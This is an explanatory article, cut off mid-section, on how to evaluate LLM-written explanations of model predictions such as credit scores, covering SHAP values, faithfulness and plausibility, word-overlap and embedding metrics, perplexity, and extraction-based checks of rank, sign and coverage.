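# Evaluating LLM-written explanations of model predictions: computed metrics, LLM judges and review by people in the field

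## Who explains what to whom, and where errors enter

An LLM-written explanation is a short text in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives the reasons for a prediction. The prediction usually comes from a different model, such as one that scores loan applicants, estimates a patient's risk of disease or forecasts next week's electricity use. The most accurate predictive models tend to be too complex for a person to follow, so researchers have developed methods that compute how much each input contributed to a prediction. These methods produce a signed number for each input, and since about 2023 researchers have been using LLMs to turn the numbers into prose.

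Lending is the standard example. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, that set requirements for telling applicants why a lender decided against them. An applicant who gets a wrong reason may spend a year fixing something that didn't affect the decision. Fluent prose makes such a mistake hard to notice, and an explanation can accurately report numbers that misrepresent the model.

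### One loan application

Take a fictitious bank whose model predicts the chance that an applicant will default. Its average prediction is 20%. For one applicant it predicts 35%. This person has missed three payments, uses 85% of the limit on their credit cards and has held the same job for nine years. A feature attribution gives each of these inputs, or features, a signed number for its share in the prediction:

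| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 20% |
| Three missed payments | +12 points |
| 85% card utilisation | +7 points |
| Nine years in one job | −4 points |
| Prediction for this applicant | 35% |

The contributions add up to 12 + 7 − 4 = 15 points, exactly the gap between 20% and 35%. They are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The formula is

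$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature *i*, *F* is the set of all features and |*F*| is their number, three in this case. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The term *v*(*S*) stands for the prediction one would expect from the model knowing only the features in *S*, so the square bracket measures how far that expectation moves on learning *i* as well. The fraction is a weight: the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

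Three features can be ordered in six ways. Suppose that learning of the missed payments raises the expected prediction by 10 points if the card utilisation is still unknown and by 14 if it is already known, because the model scores the combination as worse than the two facts separately. Card utilisation comes before the missed payments in half of the orderings, so the average is 12. Because of the same interaction, card utilisation adds either 5 points or 9, with an average of 7. The job lowers the prediction by 4 points wherever it comes. When the order is missed payments, card utilisation, job, the prediction rises from 20% to 30%, then to 39%, and drops to 35%.

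The baseline and the feature attributions always sum to the model's output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that also meet two other conditions: a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much or more. The +12 is an average over feature orderings, so the applicant cannot read it as a forecast of how their score would change with a clean payment record.

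Two other kinds of explanation come up often. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimal set of facts about a case whose removal would change the decision.

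### Three jobs for the LLM

The LLM's most limited role is narration, in which it puts the output of the predictive model and the SHAP software into words. The resulting text is called a narrative. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system of this kind for spotting money mules, people whose bank accounts carry stolen money. The system computes 280 SHAP values per account and passes the ten largest to an LLM. Analysts read the LLM's text as they sort through alerts. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains only the top three SHAP values, with a note that a positive value pushes the prediction toward the adverse outcome.

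Shortening the list of drivers leaves out information the LLM could use. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-risk system with 17 input columns and passed only the top four drivers to the LLM. On average, those four carried 72% of the total attribution, and the LLM never received the other 28%.

The LLM can also try to explain another model's prediction without attributions. It gets the applicant's data and the predicted probability and must infer the reasons. *In-Context Explainers* (2023), an early exploration, reported that LLMs could do this about as well as standard attribution methods when the prompt included a few examples.

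Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loan applications with 24 features each. When the prompt contained the correct ranking of features, the LLMs copied it almost perfectly, with one wrong feature name in 3,000 outputs ("Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years"). Without the ranking or any examples, an average of 6% to 23% of the four features an LLM picked as most important were in the real top four, depending on the LLM and the credit model. Picking at random would give about 17%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the range to 18–52%.

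The LLMs copied almost perfectly, but they only had to return a list of names. They did not have to write a sentence or state whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. All three LLMs are now well behind the best, and newer ones might guess less poorly because they may know more about how credit models usually behave. But the prompt still contains almost nothing about how this particular model behaves.

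In the remaining arrangement, the LLM makes a prediction and then explains it, which is called self-explanation. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They also asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the answers with SHAP values computed on the same model. On average, the directions agreed for 25% to 57% of the features, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. However, the researchers asked about each feature's effect in general, not in a particular case.

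Newer models seem to do better on a different test, used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Self-explanations from each of the 18 models helped other LLMs predict that model's answers in similar cases, although between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

### From the model to the reader

In narration, information passes from the model to the attributions, then to the text, and then to a reader. Errors can enter at each step, with different consequences.

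Errors can enter in the step from model to attributions. SHAP needs the expected prediction when some features are unknown, which is hard to compute if the features are related. Lundberg and Lee describe a common shortcut of treating the features as independent. In the loan example they are probably related, because people who miss payments often run high card balances too. The shortcut then scores combinations that hardly occur among real applicants, and it can shift weight from one feature to the other. For example, it might return +7 for missed payments and +12 for card utilisation when the definition gives +12 and +7. The total is still 15, so adding up the column will not expose the error, and a narrative that repeats these figures will match the table but misdescribe the model.

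The property at stake is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a narrative the word needs splitting in two. Faithfulness to the model means that the explanation correctly describes what drove the prediction. Faithfulness to the attributions means that the text correctly reports the numbers that the LLM received. The swapped SHAP values violate only the former. (Different attribution methods can also rank the same features differently, so there may be no single agreed table to start from.)

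Even a faithful attribution can leave out what an applicant most wants to know. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a record of earlier defaults ranked sixteenth of the 17 columns. Earlier defaults affected the prediction through the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflected them. A refusal letter written from those attributions would mention the grade but not the defaults.

When an LLM turns attributions into text, the typical error is a reversed sign. In the loan example, the narrative might read "nine years with one employer added to the risk", although the SHAP value of −4 means that it lowered the predicted risk. The narrative is then unfaithful to the attributions, and anyone with the table of SHAP values can see the error.

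Pratama and Tseng documented a real case in which a 34-year-old applicant who earned $92,000 a year asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the chance of default at 94%. The narrative listed age, income and the venture purpose as reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered it. It omitted the loan amount, by far the largest driver of the prediction. Phi-2, which was a small model even when it came out in 2023, generated the narrative, and one audited case is not enough to estimate an error rate. Pratama and Tseng suspect that what phi-2 had learned about credit in general, for instance that ventures are risky, overrode the figures in the prompt. That fits the case, but they did not test it.

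Larger models of that period also made mistakes. In a credit narrative that Martens and colleagues generated with GPT-4, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the data table lists the housing as rented. In the researchers' survey, members of the general public still found such narratives convincing in 93% of ratings.

Those ratings measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation and wrongly believes that it describes how the model reached the prediction.

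Errors can also enter at the last step, when the reader interprets the explanation, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the applicant reads that the missed payments added 12 points and concludes that a clean record would have meant a score of 23%. The model might well give 18%, because missed payments and card utilisation interact. The explanation has failed on simulatability, which is how well an observer can use an explanation to predict the model's outputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites earlier work in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with simulatability. It also notes that simulatability is difficult to test because people may ignore the explanation and predict the model's outputs from what they know about the world.

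Or suppose a loan officer reads the same accurate narrative, takes the orderly list of reasons as a sign that 35% must be right, and refuses the loan. The officer overlooks a letter on file in which the bank admits that two of the missed payments were its own mistake. This time the failure is in usefulness, the measured effect of an explanation on a reader's decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects with energy forecasts, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. One of the five tasks was to judge how far off a forecast was. Given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, the LLMs chose the correct range out of four 42% of the time. With a narrative added, they did so 39% of the time, a difference well within chance. Accuracy did not improve on any of the five tasks, while reported confidence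 rose. These results are a reason to run the experiment on loan officers, but they can't replace it.

When an LLM explains a prediction without being given attributions, or explains its own prediction, an evaluator has no table of attributions to check the explanation against and has to compare the explanation with the model directly.

### Formulas, judges and people

A formula is the cheapest way to evaluate an explanation. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses one LLM to write a narrative and a separate one to extract its factual content, which a program can compare with the original SHAP table. The comparison is mechanical, but its result depends on the second LLM extracting the content correctly.

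An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score or compare texts against stated criteria. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two LLM judges to rate 660 explanations of energy forecasts from 1 to 5 on accuracy, helpfulness and relevance to lay and expert readers. They acknowledge that these ratings measure the quality of the text, not whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

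People can also rate an explanation, or use it in a task while someone records their performance. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. As a counterexample, they imagine a system that highlights sensible words in the input whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn when to trust the model and their results improve, but the highlighting does not show how the model reached its answer.

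*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to actual use. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality. It suits cases where earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy. LLM judges came later, but they belong in this category even when their comments sound human.

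Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer (counterfactual simulation). Martens and colleagues used this kind of evaluation when they asked members of the public to play a bank employee.

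Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. In the loan example, loan officers would decide on actual applications, some with the narrative and some without. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add a third group that gets explanations from a human colleague, because an LLM's explanations have to help at least as much as the ones people give each other.

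## Likeness to reference texts and to ordinary language

The oldest formulas for scoring generated text come from machine translation and summarisation. Most of them score how similar a text is to a reference, a version that a person wrote or approved. Perplexity needs no reference and measures how closely a text follows the patterns of ordinary language. Researchers have applied all of these metrics to explanations, mainly because they take very little computation.

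### Shared words

Suppose someone at the bank has written a reference sentence about the loan applicant's job: "Nine years in the same job lowers the predicted risk." Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), proposed a family of metrics for comparing summaries with references. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, the text under evaluation:

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\sum_{w} \min\bigl(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(w),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(w)\bigr)}{\sum_{w} \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

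The two counts are the number of times the word *w* occurs in the candidate and in the reference. Taking the smaller count prevents repetition of a word in the candidate from adding extra matches.

If an LLM replaces "lowers" with "raises" in a ten-word reference explanation, it reverses the meaning but still scores 0.9 on ROUGE-1, because nine of the ten words match. "Long employment makes default less likely" is true but scores 0, because it shares no words with the reference. A bank that chose between the two by ROUGE-1 would send the applicant the false explanation. Such an error lowers the score even less in longer texts, by less than 0.01 for one wrong word in 150.

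Other versions of ROUGE take word order into account. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5. ROUGE-L doesn't help with the loan sentence, where the false version still scores 0.9.

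BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, starts from the candidate and asks what share of its words occur in the reference. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words and combines the four shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

*BP* is a brevity penalty that lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. The loan sentence with "raises" has shares of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7 and no brevity penalty, which gives a BLEU score of 0.66. The score is well below 0.9 only because the wrong word is in the middle of the sentence, where it interrupts many runs. Changing "Nine" to "Two" instead interrupts fewer runs and gives 0.88.

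BLEU also ignores the order of the word sequences that match the reference. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn calculated in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that one could shuffle the pieces of an 18-word translation in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score.

METEOR accepts some paraphrases. It matches single words, and also counts shared word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases as matches. If its synonym list connects "job" with "employment", the true sentence about long employment gets one match instead of none.

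### Similar meanings

Newer metrics replace words with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or a longer text, and texts used in similar ways get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings **a** and **b** by the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

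One can compare two texts by computing a single embedding for each. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the embeddings of individual tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. It pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the candidate and averages the cosine similarities, then does the same from candidate to reference and combines the two averages into one score. Because the embeddings depend on context, "employment" can match "job" without a synonym list.

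Comparing embeddings raises the true paraphrase's score, but it can also raise the false sentence's score. "Lowers" and "raises" occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close. If that pair had a similarity of 0.8 and the other nine words matched perfectly, the average would be 0.98, compared with 0.9 for ROUGE-1. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), on reconstructing language from brain recordings, warns that embedding metrics can penalise a flipped negation too lightly. It also found that fixed texts produced without using the recordings got BERTScores well above zero. A stock paragraph about credit risk could also score well above zero.

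BERTScore can also be high when a number is wrong. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.97 between a sentence describing a 2% revenue increase and the same sentence with 20%. In another example, 4% scored as more similar to 40% (0.976) than to 3.56% (0.964). The researchers also altered numbers in thousands of financial sentences. Among versions of the same sentence, BERTScore usually rated the one with the smallest change as more similar to the original than the one with the largest. Across different sentences, it gave the higher score to the pair with the smaller change only 48% of the time when the alterations followed rules such as adding a decimal or multiplying by ten. So a bank could not choose one cut-off score to catch wrong figures. The two encoders tested were BERT models from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may do better.

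BERTScores are also hard to interpret on their own because they cluster near the top of the scale. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story generation, the BERTScores of 32 system configurations, rescaled to ten points, ranged from 8.0 to 9.1, while an LLM judge's scores ranged from 3.3 to 9.4. The two methods still ranked the configurations in a fairly similar order.

BLEURT is a language model trained to predict the ratings people give to translations. This lets it learn which differences matter to raters, but those raters judged translations, not explanations of predictions. A metric's scores also depend on whose ratings it imitates, since experts and lay readers can disagree even on whether an explanation is factually correct.

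### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The language model reads from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ with *n* = *N*,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the language model assigns every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely ones. Lower values mean more predictable text.

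The perplexity formula uses no information about the applicant or the credit model. Suppose each word is one token and the language model assigns "raises" half the probability of "lowers" in the loan sentence. If the other probabilities stay the same, wrongly writing "raises" increases the sentence's perplexity by 7%. In a narrative of 150 tokens, the increase is under 0.5%. If statements that something raises risk were more common in the language model's training text, the false sentence gets the better score.

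Perplexity can still flag garbled text, although current LLMs rarely produce any. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) uses it in metrics for whether an explanation reads as a connected account of causes or just a list of features. The parts of these metrics that use perplexity change with punctuation and with how a language model splits text into tokens. *How good is my story?* tried both embeddings and perplexity on narratives written from SHAP values.

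### Agreement with human ratings

A metric that fails on invented sentences might still rank real explanations much as people do. In an early test, reported in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of causes and effects, such as one in which either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The top-rated explanations served as references.

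The researchers compared the metrics with the ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with informativeness was 0.13 for BLEU (counting matches of up to four words), 0.09 for METEOR, 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEURT. The best metrics correlated slightly less with clarity. Even these correlations may be too high, because the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

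In individual cases, word overlap could be far from people's ratings. People gave "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" 7 out of 7 on both scales, but it scored only 0.25 on ROUGE-1. "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" scored higher on ROUGE-1, at 0.36, though people gave it only a 2 and a 1.5.

People wrote all of those explanations, and LLMs have changed greatly since 2021. But the metrics' formulas haven't changed, and other tests gave similar results. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore scores agreed with people's ratings of grammar, but not with their ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. For ratings of correctness, *BEAMetrics* (2021) reports average correlations of 0.12 for BLEU and 0.14 for ROUGE-1, METEOR and BLEURT, so BLEURT's training on human ratings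 gave it almost no advantage there. For comparison, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.46 between people's ratings of explanations and the number of words in them.

*Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) reports some higher correlations, based on a survey of 15 AI researchers about explanations of why a post is or isn't abusive. The explanations came from four small open LLMs, including Llama 2, prompted and trained in several ways. On two datasets, BERTScore's correlations with the researchers' ratings were 0.80 and 0.91, METEOR's were 0.64 and 0.89, and BLEU's were 0.27 and 0.11. These correlations come from ranking set-ups (an LLM with one way of prompting or training it) rather than individual explanations. Averaging over many explanations cancels out much of the error on each one,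 so a correlation of 0.91 does not mean that BERTScore can pick out a bad explanation.

The references followed a fixed template that listed the hateful words or the implied statement, and the experts did not rate 39% of them as good, so a text could match a reference closely and still explain the post badly. After seeing the LLMs' explanations, the experts lowered their ratings of such explanations by an average of 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. Of the experts, 73% said a good explanation should fit human reasoning, and 20% said it should fit the model's.

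That preference is for plausibility, and likeness to a human-written reference also measures plausibility at best. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses a similarity metric explicitly to measure plausibility. A loan officer who writes a reference without seeing the SHAP values describes why an officer might refuse the loan, but the credit model may have relied on other factors.

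*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a system that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts from the case documents and explains each prediction in five fixed parts, from the facts to the conclusion. Three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four LLMs. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on clarity, the link between facts and outcome, and usefulness to a legal professional. The table shows the average of the three ratings beside the metrics (in percent) for a set of 56 Supreme Court appeals.

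| LLM | Advocates' rating | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.63 | 1.25 | 33.90 | 82.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.13 | 1.01 | 32.12 | 82.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.50 | 1.91 | 31.17 | 82.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.35 | 4.16 | 36.13 | 82.23 |

Qwen2.5-7B did worst with the advocates but had the highest BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores. The advocates' two favourites had the lowest BLEU scores. Those two had the highest BERTScores, but all four BERTScores lie within 0.6 points of each other and vary by about 0.3 points between runs. Nair and Anish point out that the reference explanations differ from Vichara's five-part texts in form and level of detail, so the metrics partly measure a difference in format. All four LLMs are from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is of little help in choosing an LLM for a court today.

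Word overlap can work when the range of good answers is narrow. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with the grades people gave to 45 case solutions without knowing who or what had written them. This may be because such solutions have a set structure and vocabulary.

### Uses that remain

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. These correlations supported using BLEU to compare translation systems during development, but not to judge individual texts or systems for tasks other than translation. Only one paper compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people performed a task, and its correlations were low or negative.

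Callison-Burch and colleagues recommend BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. They examined seven Arabic–English translation entries from 2005. The entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU, because English speakers had edited its output and its wording differed from the rest. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in people's ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved when that entry was included, and 87% when it was left out.

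A bank could use these metrics to detect changes in wording by keeping a fixed set of test applicants with narratives that reviewers have approved, and generating new narratives for the same applicants whenever it changed the prompt or the LLM. If average ROUGE-1 fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the wording would have drifted and someone should read the new texts. A steady score would not rule out a reversed sign, such as a narrative saying that a feature raised the prediction when it lowered it. The bank could also use the set to help compare two prompts that ask for the same length and format, but not to compare a terse LLM with a wordy one.

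Self-BLEU measures how similar a system's outputs are to each other, so it needs no reference texts. *Situated Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that a system that answered every problem with "It is what it is" would score the maximum of 1. A high score might mean that applicants with different problems are all getting the same letter, though a strict template also raises it.

The narratives sent to applicants usually have no reference text, because each applicant has different data and gets a new narrative. If a bank paid someone to write a reference for each applicant, it could send that text and would not need the LLM's. A program could create references by filling in a template from the SHAP table, but ROUGE would then give a lower score to every narrative that departed from the template's wording. Checking the narrative's claims directly against the table makes more sense.

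## Agreement between the text and the feature attributions

A program that compares a narrative with a SHAP table needs a way to read the narrative. Researchers tried two ways in 2024. In one, an LLM extracts the narrative's claims without seeing the SHAP values, and a few lines of code compare the claims with the table. In the other, an LLM judge gets both the narrative and the table and grades how well they match by a rubric, a set of written criteria and score levels.

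### Rank, sign and value

Suppose an LLM tells the loan applicant: "The main reason for your score of 35% is that you use 85% of your card limit. Your three missed payments also raised it, and so did your nine years in the same job." The applicant's data are reported correctly, but the two largest drivers are in the wrong order, and the nine years lowered the predicted risk.

*How good is my story?*, by Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens at the University of Antwerp, proposes using an LLM to extract three items for each feature a narrative mentions: its importance rank, the sign of its effect and its value. The value is the applicant's own figure, such as 85%, not the SHAP value. Features are ranked by absolute SHAP value, so one that strongly lowers the risk can come first. In the table below, the correct entries are in brackets.

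| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 (1) | + (+) | 3 (3) |
| Card utilisation | 1 (2) | + (+) | 85% (85%) |
| Years in one job | 3 (3) | + (−) | 9 (9) |

The same formula gives a score for each column:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n - n_{\varnothing}} \sum_{j \,:\, x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here *n* is the number of features the narrative mentions, *x*ⱼ is the extracted rank, sign or value of feature *j*, and *x*ⱼ* is the correct one. The term δ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The symbol ∅ marks an item the extractor could not find in the text, and *n*∅ is the number of such items. The faulty narrative has a rank agreement of 1/3, a sign agreement of 2/3 and a value agreement of 3/3.

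Keeping the three scores separate makes sense because the errors have different consequences. If the explanation ranks the features in the wrong order, the applicant might pay down a credit card when the missed payments mattered more. An error in sign means the applicant reads that a stable job counts against them.

Rank agreement is a coarse measure because it counts one swap as two wrong ranks, whether the SHAP values are 12 and 7 or 4.1 and 4.0. The Antwerp researchers mention that it could be refined with weights or with Kendall's tau, a statistic based on how many pairs of features are in the right order. The faulty narrative has two of the three pairs in the right order.

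The original formula leaves out items missing from the narrative, but *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts them as correct. If a narrative about three features states only one value and gets it wrong, its value agreement is 0 by the original formula and 2/3 by the second method. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even though the metrics have almost the same names.

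### Coverage

A narrative can score perfectly on all three measures by leaving things out. If the loan narrative put the missed payments first, card utilisation second and never mentioned the job, each score would be 2/2. Coverage measures such omissions as the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features in the text:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|} = \frac{12 + 7}{12 + 7 + 4} = \frac{19}{23} \approx 83\%$$

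The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel out. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports 94% coverage for its narratives.

The narrative's coverage is fairly high, at 83%, even though it omits the only feature in the applicant's favour. Calculating coverage separately for features that raised the risk and those that lowered it would reveal the omission, with coverage of 100% for the first group and 0% for the second.

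The result also depends on whether coverage is calculated against the drivers listed in the prompt or against the full attribution. In Pratama and Tseng's credit system, a narrative that named all four drivers in the prompt would cover 100% of that list but, on average, only 72% of the full attribution.

Pratama and Tseng use three simpler yes-or-no checks. The narrative must mention only features supplied in the prompt, any direction it states must match the attribution's sign, and it must name the largest driver. The phi-2 narrative about the 34-year-old applicant failed all three. They recommend that a lender run these checks on each text before sending it and use a fixed template if any check fails.

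### How well the extraction works

*How good is my story?* tested its scores on three public datasets, used to predict whether a football team would win a man-of-the-match award, whether a loan applicant was a good credit risk, and whether a student would pass. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each dataset and picked 20 cases from each, ten for each outcome. Four LLMs from 2024 then wrote a narrative for each of the 60 cases. Their prompt contained the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's average in the training data. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives from the same instructions. GPT-4o did all the extraction. The researchers ran the whole procedure four times because LLM outputs vary even at the most predictable setting. The table gives the lowest and highest average across those runs.

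| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| The researchers | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |

The LLMs copied values more reliably than the people did and reported signs about as accurately. Some of the lower rank scores reflect wording too vague to show which feature mattered more. The prompt also made a large difference. With a shorter prompt that had the same data but less guidance on rank and sign, rank agreement fell to between 0.64 and 0.80 and sign agreement to between 0.77 and 0.92.

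These scores depend on accurate extraction. To test whether GPT-4o would miss faulty narratives, the researchers had it write 60 from tables in which they had shuffled the SHAP values among the features. The extraction revealed at least one wrong rank or sign in all 60. But a shuffled table usually causes several errors, and finding any one of them was enough to pass, so the test gives little idea of how often the extractor would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct narrative. Sixty narratives is also a small sample, since an extractor that missed 5% of them on average would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 60.

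To measure the false alarm rate, the researchers used their own 60 narratives. The extractor flagged eight, of which seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording and one was a false alarm. The researchers assumed that the 52 unflagged narratives were correct, so the rate was 1 in 53.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* includes a more direct check. Its researchers compared 100 of the extractions with the narratives by hand and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the six errors concerned a sign, which is about one wrong sign in 300, since each narrative covers three main features. They chose a version of Grok 4.20 as the extractor because LLMs tend to favour text from their own family, and Grok's developer had made none of the LLMs that wrote the narratives.

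Ranks are harder to extract. He and Martens had five LLMs read the same 100 narratives, and the average rank agreement ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the LLM and the run. One football narrative described the second most important feature as having "slightly" improved the team's chances and the third as a "minor" boost. Another listed its four features in the right order but introduced the last one with "most critically". A majority vote among the five LLMs reduced the mistakes but was still wrong in 18 cases. In ten of those, two of the LLMs had read the text correctly; in four, only one had; and in the other four, none had. With texts like these, a better remedy than voting is to write the narrative so that it is clear which factor came first.

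### Embeddings and perplexity

*How good is my story?* also tested metrics that don't require extracting ranks and signs. For each of the 60 narratives they had written, the researchers looked for the most similar of GPT-4o's 60. When they measured similarity by the cosine similarity of embeddings from a leading 2024 model, the closest match explained the same case for 42 of the 60 narratives. When they used BLEURT, the closest match explained the same case for 29.

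Embedding similarity can often show which case a text is about, but it barely changes when the text is wrong. When the LLMs wrote from attribution tables with every sign and the feature order reversed, the average similarity to the human texts dropped by at most 0.011, from about 0.92 or 0.93. A bank could hardly set a threshold to catch a drop that small.

The researchers' prompt asked each LLM to suggest why a feature might have had its effect, for example that aggressive play is unpopular in football. SHAP tables contain no such reasons to check these assumptions against, so the researchers used perplexity to assess how reasonable they were. To test this measure, they extracted 50 assumptions, discarded three that only restated data, and rewrote the other 47 to make them unreasonable. Perplexity rose for all but five, as expected if it measures how reasonable a claim is.

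Perplexity failed in the case that mattered, the narratives from reversed tables. The perplexity of their assumptions went down for Llama and Mistral and showed no consistent change for GPT-4o and Claude. An LLM asked to explain why scoring goals hurts a team will write something that sounds sensible, and such text has low perplexity. He and Martens repeated the test, found only negligible differences and dropped the metric.

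### Signs that defy common sense

The most informative result in *How good is my story?* came from extracting the signs in those same narratives. To build a reversed table, the researchers reversed the order of the four features and flipped each one's sign. The table might then list scoring five goals, for instance, as lowering a team's chance of the award. The researchers gave the LLMs no hint that anything was wrong.

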